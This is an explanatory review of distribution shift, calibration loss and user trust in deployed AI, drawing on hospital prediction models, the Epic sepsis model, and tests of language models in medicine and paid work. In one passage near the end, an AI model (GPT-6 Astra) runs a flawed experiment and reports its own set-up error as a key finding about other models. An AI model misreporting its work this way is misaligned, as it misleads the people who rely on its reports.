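# How changing conditions undermine validated AI performance and alter user trust

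## What does a validation result promise, and when is trust in it appropriate?

Validation means testing a system on a defined set of cases to estimate how well it will perform in use. For example, a hospital runs a sepsis-prediction model on last year's patient records and counts how often it was right. A carmaker drives an automated vehicle through a list of road situations. A company tests a language model on a few hundred typical customer questions before using it to answer customers. The result is usually one or two numbers. Buyers, regulators, and the doctor or driver who has to decide whether to follow the system then rely on that result, even though they had no part in the test.

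Conditions keep changing after a system is tested. Patients grow older, hospitals replace their scanners, customers ask about new products, and the provider may replace the model itself. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it handles in use. Performance may then fall below the test result without users knowing, and they may keep accepting output that has become unreliable. They may also lose trust after a few visible errors and reject advice that is still good. Most of the evidence on lost performance comes from medical prediction models, while most of the evidence on trust comes from psychology and engineering, where researchers first studied pilots, ships' crews and plant operators.

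### An estimate for particular cases

A validation result is an estimate of average performance on cases from a certain population, with inputs measured in a certain way, over a certain period. Validation is internal when the test cases come from the same population as the development data, and external when they come from another place or a later time. External validation is the harder test, but it too describes only the setting where it took place. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, call a single external validation "only a snapshot". One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a patient admitted with Covid-19 will die in hospital. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.77 on average, but the expected range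 for a new group of patients was 0.63 to 0.87, so a hospital could tell little from the average alone about how well the model would perform on its own patients.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* argues that the term "validated" is ill defined and that people wrongly take it as approval for clinical use because it suggests some fixed level of usefulness.

A test can also mislead from the first day if its cases come from the wrong population. Early in the pandemic, researchers trained models to recognise Covid-19 on chest scans and took their comparison images from a widely used dataset. Many did not realise that those images came from children. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2022) report in *DC-Check* that the models seemed to detect Covid-19 but had learned to tell adults from children, so their scores, though accurate for the test set, were of no use on a ward.

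### AUROC, calibration and the decision threshold

Many predictive models give each case a probability. Discrimination is how well those probabilities rank the cases. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a random patient who has the disease than to a random patient who does not. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, it can stay the same even when the probabilities themselves are badly wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model used before surgery to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but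 a woman who almost certainly has cancer would be given a risk below 1%.

Model calibration is the match between the stated probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in every 100 patients with a stated risk of 10% turn out to have the disease. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how much calibration can affect treatment decisions. Two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease had nearly the same AUROC in a test on two million patients, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a stated risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the better calibrated QRISK2-2011.

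Overestimation across the board is one way for calibration to go wrong. Another is for the probabilities to be too extreme, and the calibration slope measures this. Analysts take the model's stated probabilities $\hat p$ and fit an equation to the observed outcomes, which *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* writes as

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(\hat p), \qquad \text{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

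Here $\beta$ is the slope, ideally 1, and $\alpha$ is the intercept, ideally 0. Suppose the intercept is 0 and the slope is 0.5. A predicted risk of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, then corresponds to actual odds of 3 to 1, or a risk of 75%. A predicted risk of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of 25%. The Covid-19 model had an average slope of 0.50, so its confident predictions should have been much less confident.

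The decision threshold is the probability at which someone acts, and choosing it is a judgement about harms. Doctors often use 10% for ADNEX, accepting that up to nine women with a benign tumour will undergo advanced surgery for each woman with a malignant one. Clinicians from several countries, consulted by the developers, gave thresholds ranging from 5% (up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (up to three for every two). A model's test performance may be good enough at one threshold but poor at another, so Van Calster and colleagues hold that there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful.

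### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let X stand for the input (a patient's age, symptoms and blood values) and Y for the correct answer (ill or not ill). A test set is a sample from the joint distribution of X and Y, and that distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

We can describe the data by how common each kind of input is and how often each answer goes with inputs of that kind, or by how common each answer is and what cases with that answer look like.

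Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a kiosk might use a model to predict its ice-cream sales from the temperature. A hot summer brings many days above 35 degrees, which were rare in the training data, but customers buy as much at any given temperature as before.

Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a far larger share of people who visit a family doctor with a cough have influenza in January than in June, but influenza produces the same symptoms in both months.

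In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, if a 70-square-metre flat sells for more after interest rates fall, a model trained on last year's prices will underestimate its price even though the flat has not changed. Usage of "concept drift" varies, and Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, reserve it for cases where P(X) also changes.

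Covariate shift can lower a model's performance even though the rule connecting input and answer hasn't changed, because the model learns only an approximation of that rule and learns it best where it had the most examples. Bayram and Ahmed trained standard classifiers on artificial data clustered around one point, then moved or stretched the cluster without changing the rule. With two input variables, the most robust method lost between 0.1% and 2.08% of its performance. With four variables, losses exceeded 25% in most cases, and the complexity of the rule mattered most. Knowing that the inputs have shifted is therefore a poor guide to how much performance the model has lost.

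The AUROC can also fall when a model estimates every patient's risk correctly. If the new patients resemble one another more than the old ones did, their true risks lie closer together and no model could rank them as well. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular models on data from clinical trials, whose participants tend to be alike. The median AUROC dropped from 0.76 to 0.64, and about a third of the drop came from the patients being more alike.

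The definitions overlap. By Bayes' rule, a change in how common a disease is also changes the chance that a patient with given symptoms has it, so a prevalence shift changes P(Y|X) and looks like concept drift. Which description is more useful depends mostly on what causes what. Diseases cause symptoms, so a disease's symptoms tend to stay the same when its prevalence changes. Temperature drives ice-cream sales, so sales at a given temperature are more likely to stay the same when the weather changes.

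### The same model with more false alarms

Prevalence shift can strongly affect users even when every standard property of the model stays the same. For example, suppose a test has 90% sensitivity (it raises an alert for 90% of the people who are ill) and 90% specificity (it stays silent for 90% of those who are not). It is used on 1,000 people in a clinic where 10% are ill, and then on 1,000 people in a clinic where 2% are.

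| Per 1,000 people | 10% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with alert | 90 | 18 |
| Healthy, with alert | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 50% | about 16% |
| Ill, without alert | 10 | 2 |
| Share of silences that are right | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| All answers that are right | 90% | 90% |

The model has not changed. It separates ill from healthy people as well as before, and its overall accuracy is still 90%. Yet a nurse who used to see one false alarm for each true one now sees more than five, because most of the true alarms have gone while the number of false alarms has risen only slightly, from 90 to 98. After such a move, the nurse should trust an alert much less and the absence of an alert a little more.

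Calibration suffers in the same way. If a model that learned its probabilities in the first clinic estimates a patient's risk at 50%, the correct estimate for an identical patient in the second clinic would be about 16%. Van Calster and colleagues describe how a model from a setting where disease is common tends to overestimate risk where it is less common, as when a regional hospital adopts a model from a university hospital.

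When a model moves between clinics, prevalence is rarely the only thing that changes. Van Calster and colleagues also report a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at specialised cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. The AUROCs were 0.90 to 0.95 in the cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 in the others. If only prevalence had differed, the AUROCs would have been equal, so the patients must have differed in other ways too.

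A warning is less likely to be correct when the event it predicts is rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* applies this to cars, where collisions are so uncommon that even a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming.

### Changes that the equations describe poorly

Any analysis based on P(X) and P(Y|X) assumes that X records the case accurately. In working systems, that assumption is often the first to fail. For example, a laboratory changes its software and one blood value stops arriving, so the program fills in a default. Or a result that was always present in the historical data reaches the live system two hours after the prediction. These events can be described as changes in P(X), but the patients are the same as before, and it is the data connection that needs repair, not the model.

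An input's meaning can also change while its name stays the same. Wynants and colleagues, in work summarised by Van Calster and colleagues, examined the records of 2,407 patients seen by 40 clinicians. The share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% across clinicians. When the researchers asked why, they found that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy and that some had enquired more thoroughly than others. Better measurement does not solve the problem by itself, because a model trained on sloppy values may perform worse when given careful ones.

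Sometimes a model learns patterns in hospital workflow as well as signs of disease. A model for finding hip fractures on X-ray images had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, weight and history, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. A hospital that buys new scanners, or tells its staff to mark fewer orders as urgent, could remove much of the information such a model relies on, even if its patients stay the same.

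A new workflow can also make a system less useful, even when its predictions are as good as before. If an alert that used to reach a nurse at the bedside now goes to an inbox that someone reads at the end of the shift, the benefit disappears even though the AUROC is unchanged. Acting on predictions can also change the outcomes being predicted, which researchers call a performative effect.

In driving automation, a system's operational design domain is the set of conditions for which its makers designed it, such as types of road, speeds, weather and light. A traffic-jam assistant might be designed for motorways with a central barrier, at speeds below 60 kilometres an hour, by day and without heavy rain. Test results from inside the domain give no assurance outside it. The domain also doesn't specify how often each permitted condition occurs, so a car that moves from a dry region to one with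 light rain every other day may never leave its domain and still run a different risk from the one its makers measured. A medical model could have a similar list of conditions, such as age range, type of scanner and kind of hospital, and the same caution would apply.

Shifts differ in pace. A new scanner or software release changes the inputs overnight, while an ageing population changes them over a decade, and performance may never drop sharply enough for anyone to notice. Shifts also differ in how long they last. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, separates acute failures, after which the automation regains its old capability, from chronic ones such as a software bug.

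Many shifts do no harm. The new cases may be easier than the old ones, or may differ in something the model does not use. Even a real loss of calibration matters only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose doctors operate when the predicted risk is 10% or higher. If a model predicts 3% when the true risk is 1%, its estimate is three times too high, but nobody's treatment changes. If it predicts 12% when the true risk is 8%, the relative error is smaller, but patients have surgery that they would not have had with an accurate estimate.

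### Trust and reliance

Whether a shift hurts anyone depends on the people who receive the output. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Other researchers they review emphasize a person's willingness to be vulnerable. A workable definition combines both: trust is a person's belief that the system will help in a situation where it could fail, and their willingness to depend on it.

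Reliance is a person's behaviour towards the output, whether they accept, check or ignore it. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Operators' confidence in their own skill also matters. In the studies that Lee and See review, operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to choose manual control, while those with low self-confidence and high trust tended to choose the automation.

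People over-rely on a system when they accept wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject right advice. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call these failures misuse and disuse, terms that later researchers adopted. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

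Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, abuse, for the decision by designers and managers to automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who must work with it. They also say that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that there are often many of them because designers balance false alarms against missed events without considering how rare the event is. The nurse in the second clinic faces the same problem, even if the model was well designed, because moving it to a place with less disease is enough to produce false alarms that lead people to ignore it.

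Whether people rely on an automated aid too much or too little can depend on when they see its answer. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. Some students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. Their error rate was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so over-reliance was the bigger problem, and this held whether the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Other students saw the aid's answer only after giving their own, and then chose whether a small reward should depend on their answers or the aid's. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% chose their own answers.

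### The trust gap

The trust gap is the difference between how reliable a person believes the system to be and how reliable it is on the present task. If a radiologist believes that a system is right 90% of the time and it is now right 70% of the time, the gap is 20 percentage points of excess trust. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust and too little trust distrust. They also describe two properties of trust that a single average doesn't capture. Resolution is how finely trust follows capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system's capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. The nurse in the second clinic needs functional specificity because alerts have become less reliable and silences slightly more reliable, so a single overall level of trust cannot fit both.

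Users normally see a validation result before they have any experience with the system, and it serves as a kind of credential. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers as a category because of the training and regulation behind the title, regardless of the individual. The word "validated" plausibly works the same way. Lee and See consider this kind of trust fragile because it rests on what is normal for the category and can collapse when circumstances are abnormal. It may equally last too long if circumstances change and the system is still described as validated.

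The gap between users' trust and a system's performance is hard to measure. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 British adults without medical training to judge the output of a skin lesion classifier on 15 cases each, then compared their ratings with its actual performance on those cases. The participants had trouble distinguishing their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and their ratings did not match performance more closely over the 15 cases. When researchers ask people how much they trust a system, the answers may therefore partly reflect how trustworthy or accurate people think its predictions are.

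### When to accept the system's answer

Whether a person should rely on a system depends on how it compares with the alternative, usually the person's own judgement, and not on its reliability alone. Dzindolet and colleagues frame the choice in terms of gains and losses, where a rational user relies on the aid only when that does better than ignoring it.

If a person is right 80% of the time alone and a system is right 90% of the time, the person gains 10 percentage points of accuracy by accepting every answer the system gives. If conditions then change and the system's accuracy falls to 70%, the same habit makes the person 10 points less accurate than they would be alone.

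When a system's accuracy falls below a person's own, that person may still do better by relying on it for some cases than by ignoring it. Suppose the fall to 70% comes from a new type of patient who makes up half the cases. The system is right on only 50% of these but still right on 90% of the familiar half, while the person is right on 80% of both. Someone who accepts the system's answers on familiar cases and uses their own judgement on new ones will be right 85% of the time, compared with 70% for always accepting the system's answers and 80% for always rejecting them. Average accuracy is enough to choose between always accepting and always rejecting, but a user who can tell whether the system or the person is more likely to be right in each case gains more.

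On this view, accepting a wrong answer is not always a mistake in reliance. The person who accepted everything from the 90% system took wrong advice in one case out of ten. Each of those cases counts as over-reliance by the definition above, but accepting everything was still the better of the two policies available. We learn little about a doctor's reliance from a single outcome, good or bad.

Deciding case by case whether to rely on a system is hard, because users must judge both the system's chance of being right and their own. People misjudge their own chances too. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. A well-calibrated model can help users judge the system, because they can see that a prediction with a stated probability of 55% needs a closer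 look than one with 98%. But according to Van Calster and colleagues, calibration usually suffers more than discrimination when a model is used in another place or at a later time. After such a shift, the stated probabilities are therefore likely to be a poor guide to when users should take over.

All of this assumes that there is a correct answer and that somebody can eventually find it. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that much current use of AI does not meet these conditions. In their example, a hiker in fog with a storm coming asks an AI tool for the best path and gets the shortest one. The advice is correct, but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is hurt. Perhaps the hiker should have waited, turned back, or asked for something other than the shortest route, but a measure of whether trust matched accuracy would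 not capture any of that. They also argue that a system may change its user's goals during a conversation, including the goals the user would judge it by. They still consider it sound to match trust to performance for well-defined problems, such as whether a tumour is malignant or whether there is a car in the next lane. When a language model helps someone decide whether to change careers, it is much less clear what a validation result would estimate, and a trust gap may be impossible to measure.

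## How much performance do deployed systems lose, and why?

When a task has a clear right answer, such as whether a patient develops sepsis, researchers can measure performance loss by leaving a deployed system unchanged and comparing its live results with its validation result. Most studies of deployed medical AI look at a single point in time, so they can show that a system performs worse than expected, but not whether or when it declined. A low AUROC could mean that the system slowly got worse or that it never suited its hospital.

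### Four hospital systems that nobody changed

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. System A estimates a ward patient's risk of needing intensive care within 24 hours. System B estimates the risk of sepsis in the emergency department and on the wards. System C uses laboratory results and patient records to support diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics. System D uses measurements from CT and MR images to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days. Kopanitsa excluded any system that engineers had retrained or adjusted. Nobody altered the models, their inputs, their alert thresholds or their purpose during the study, so the results show how models perform without maintenance.

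| | AUROC at validation | AUROC, first 6 months | AUROC, later | Slope at validation | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| System B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| System C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| System D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

All four systems passed validation with calibration slopes close to the ideal of 1, then got worse. The AUROC losses, which look small, are easier to judge as errors in ranking. Out of 100 pairs, each with one patient who had the bad outcome and one who did not, System D ranked 14 in the wrong order at validation and 21 later. For System A, the number rose from 18 to 22.

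### What a slope of 0.71 means for a patient

If the calibration intercept stays at 0, the slope works as an exponent on the odds:

$$\text{actual odds} = (\text{stated odds})^{0.71}$$

A stated risk of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Raising those odds to the power 0.71 gives about 2.7 to 1, or a risk of 73%. A stated risk of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, which become about 1 to 8, or a risk of 11%. The error at the low end probably matters more. Among 1,000 patients whom the model puts at 5%, staff would expect 50 to deteriorate, but about 110 would.

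This example leaves out the change in System A's intercept, which fell from 0.02 to −0.36. A negative intercept lowers the actual risk at every stated value. If the intercept and slope belong in the same equation, a stated risk of 80% corresponds to an actual risk of about 65%, and a stated 5% to about 8%. System A would then have overstated high risks more, and understated low risks less, than the slope alone suggests.

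System A adds patients to the ward team's review list when their predicted risk passes a threshold. Errors of this kind change which patients are on the list and how many there are, even while the model still ranks patients almost as well as before.

### Does calibration fail first?

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration degrades earlier and more consistently than discrimination. Systems A and B fit this pattern. In their first six months, the AUROC fell by only 0.01, within the margin of error, while the calibration slopes dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed the loss of calibration.

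System D did not follow the pattern of calibration failing first. Its AUROC had already fallen by 0.03 in the first six months, while its calibration slope of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.02) was still compatible with perfect calibration. The intercept had moved slightly, to −0.08, so ranking and calibration seem to have begun slipping at about the same time. Between validation and later use, System D's AUROC fell the most of any system, by 0.07, and its slope fell the least. Anyone who assumed that calibration always fails first and monitored only the slope would have underestimated the problem.

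Averages over the four systems hide the differences between them. Between validation and the first six months, the calibration slope fell by 0.11 on average and the AUROC by 0.02, and Kopanitsa found the same pattern when defining early use as three or nine months. But about half of the average AUROC loss came from System D alone. A bigger change in slope also doesn't by itself mean a bigger loss, because the two measures have different scales and a useful model's AUROC can only range from 0.5 to 1. Two of the systems clearly support the general claim, System C weakly supports it, and the fourth does not.

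### Missing and late inputs

To look for causes, Kopanitsa compared the decline in calibration slope with changes in the patients and the data supply. The patient factors included age and other demographics, case mix, and how common the outcome was. The data factors included the share of inputs missing when the model made its prediction, how late data arrived, and whether particular inputs were available at all.

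The data-supply indicators tracked the decline much better than the patient indicators did. Kopanitsa expressed each link as a standardised coefficient, the change in slope, in standard deviations, associated with a rise of one standard deviation in the indicator. The coefficients for missing inputs ranged from −0.21 in System D to −0.42 in System A. Those for demographics ranged from −0.03 to −0.06, and none differed clearly from zero. Late data was clearly linked to the decline in every system except C. When Kopanitsa repeated the analysis four times, leaving out a different system each time, the data-supply indicators explained 21 to 28% of the variation in performance, and the patient indicators explained 5 to 7%.

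In Systems A and B, the gaps in the data grew most in recent vital signs, laboratory values still pending at prediction time, and fields that nurses and doctors fill in during care. A model trained on complete records then has to estimate a patient's risk without, for example, the latest blood pressure. In System D, the image-processing step more often failed to deliver all of its measurements, and input availability was the factor most strongly linked to the decline. This may be why System D lost ranking ability in particular, since a model cannot use a measurement it does not receive to rank one patient above another.

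Prevalence shift, which can cause many false alarms, seems to have contributed little to the performance loss here. The outcome's prevalence stayed between 8.7% and 9.1% in System A and changed by less than one percentage point in the other three systems.

These associations may not be causal. Any two things that each drift in one direction over two years will correlate, and because the figures are monthly, each system has only about two dozen data points. A third factor, such as crowded wards, could also both delay the paperwork and change which patients deteriorate. Kopanitsa claims only that the available measures of patient change followed the decline less closely, not that the patients stayed the same.

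Some of the early drop may have causes other than ageing. The slope had fallen by an average of 0.08 within three months, which is fast for a gradual process. Part of that fall may reflect the move from historical records to live use. Doctors who act on a warning may also prevent the event it predicted, which would make the model look worse than it is.

The study covers one organisation and keeps the systems anonymous, so nobody can check the results against other hospitals that use the same products. Kopanitsa warns against treating the size of the losses as universal. The study also measured predictions but not their effects on patients. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that a decline in a model's performance does not always reduce its benefit, because clinicians may override predictions they no longer find useful.

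### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known disappointment in medical AI is a different kind of case, a sepsis prediction model that Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Independent researchers who tested it on their own patients mostly found that it performed poorly. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUROCs in these external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

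Fosset and colleagues present the results for Epic's sepsis model as a clear example of drift, in which performance "declined substantially over time" as practice, coding and patients changed. The evidence for that is weak, because the results come from different hospitals and so show variation between places. Showing a decline would require at least two measurements of the same model in the same place. Fosset and colleagues also mention that the international definition of sepsis changed in 2016, so models trained on the old definition did badly against the new one. But that change came two years before Epic released its model, so it would have hurt performance from the start.

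*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests causes in the model's design. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, although doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. Its developers had also compared it with non-clinical outcome labels, and it generalised poorly across hospitals.

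Those evaluations do not apply to Epic's current product, a second version released in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes how this version replaced a regression formula with fixed weights with a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own data, and how it targets the newer definition of sepsis. By August 2025, organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the second version, although more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

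Wong and colleagues tested both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. All four sites had tuned the new version to their own patients beforehand, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new design.

Results for the new version still varied considerably between sites. The table shows them at the score threshold that detects 60% of sepsis cases.

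| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but sepsis was rarest there, so its alerts were not the most trustworthy. The scores also do not transfer between hospitals. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37. Wong and colleagues think the model does better with infections patients already have on arrival than with those that develop in hospital, which are more complex. The two sites with the lowest AUROCs were large referral centres, where sepsis tended to begin later in the stay.

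Measured performance also depends on what counts as a case. The figures above treat a whole hospital visit as one case. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and if each score is judged on whether sepsis follows within the next four hours, the AUROCs drop to between 0.75 and 0.86 and only 2 to 4% of alerts are correct. A hospital that compares its own figure with a vendor's may therefore find an apparent loss that comes from counting cases differently. None of these figures include patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the analysis left them out on the developer's advice. At Michigan, they made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

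### Where the 91% figure comes from

The widely repeated claim that 91% of AI models degrade over time comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which used historical datasets and did not study any deployed systems. The 32 datasets covered temperature and humidity in Basel, patient waiting times at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports, and the share prices of 11 large companies. The researchers tested four standard kinds of model on each dataset (a linear regression, two methods that combine decision trees, and a small neural network), which gave 128 combinations of model and dataset.

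For each combination they simulated many deployments. They picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested it on data from some random number of days later. They then divided the later error by the error at the time of training:

$$E_{rel}(dT)=\frac{MSE(t_0+dT)}{MSE(t_0)}$$

Here MSE is the mean squared error, $t_0$ is the date of training and $dT$ is the age of the model in days. A value of 2 means the squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations.

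The paper gives no cut-off for what counted as degradation. Elsewhere it uses a doubling of the error as a limit, but only to illustrate how four models aged on two of the datasets. The 91% therefore includes an unknown mix of slight and severe losses. It also depends on the choice of data. Share prices account for 44 of the 128 combinations, and models built from decision trees can hardly predict a price above those they have already seen, so a steady rise in the market would be enough to make them fail. Nobody retrained the simulated models, whereas a bank or an airline might retrain its models every week.

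The study is better evidence of how models age than of how many do. Vela and colleagues chose data without sudden jumps, yet some models still failed abruptly after performing well for a long time. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate, so the data alone cannot explain the difference. In other cases, the typical error hardly grew but the errors varied more, which made individual predictions less reliable.

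Some losses also reversed. Errors in predicting flight delays and patient waits rose and fell in a yearly cycle, although the original data showed no obvious seasons. Training a weather model on three months of data instead of twelve made its cycle of errors stronger, with higher peaks. A hospital that validates a model in spring and rechecks it in autumn might mistake such a cycle for permanent decline, or miss the bad season.

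### Models that held up

Some models in the same studies continued to perform well. In Vela and colleagues' simulations, some models of patient traffic and weather kept virtually the same error for several years, despite a downward trend in the patient data and strong seasonal patterns in the weather data.

System C was the most stable of Kopanitsa's four systems. Its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.82, which could be due to chance. Its calibration slope also fell, to 0.85. With an intercept of 0, this means that a predicted probability of 80% corresponds to an actual probability of 76%, and a predicted 5% to about 8%. Few doctors would decide differently because of these gaps. Missing inputs increased less in System C than in Systems A and B, but this can't fully explain its stability, because the same was true of System D, which was less stable.

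Epic's own tests of its second model were, unusually for a developer, a fair guide to how it performed in hospitals. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and in live use at four other health systems the model scored between 0.82 and 0.92. However, Wong and colleagues collected the live data right after each site switched the model on and did not report how performance changed over time, so their results don't show whether it has stayed that good.

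It is hard to judge how common such cases are. Researchers have little reason to write a paper about a model that keeps working, so published cases probably make losses look more frequent than they are.

### From test scores to real use in language models

General-purpose language models can perform far below their test scores as soon as they are deployed, because the tests measure something different from what people use the models for. This initial gap is larger, as far as is known, than the one that develops over time.

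*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured such a gap in a randomised trial led from Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of everyday medical situations, named the conditions that might be responsible, and chose what to do on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a website such as the National Health Service's.

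When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better at choosing the level of care than the fourth group, who had no language model, and that group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

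In the conversation transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of cases, so part of the performance loss occurred before participants judged the models' suggestions. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them the first message left out information the model needed. In the terms used for predictive models, the inputs had shifted from the complete case descriptions used in the test to the partial descriptions users supplied. The models were also sensitive to wording. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

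The rest of the loss came after the model had answered. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. The participants' final lists were shorter but hardly more accurate, with 39% correct, so people were not good at picking the right suggestion, a problem that testing the model alone could not reveal.

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human users would have predicted the outcome. They first gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions, while people who used it for the matching situation succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and did poorly in different situations than real people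 did.

The trial ran in the autumn of 2024, and today's models are much stronger. The participants also weren't ill, and might have given more detail about symptoms of their own. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but leave open whether people using them will do better. A model that asks good questions could recover much of what was lost in the first messages, but more medical knowledge would not, since the tested models could already name a relevant condition in 19 cases out of 20.

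Outside medicine, the Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, to a standard that a paying client would accept. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, so the gap with professionals is narrowing quickly. The index is a test rather than a record of a deployed system, but it is much closer to paid work than an exam is.

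The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities. Readers of its report would have had to inspect the set-up to find the mistake.

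A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the successors of those two. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, so leading the index did not guarantee that a model could do the work.

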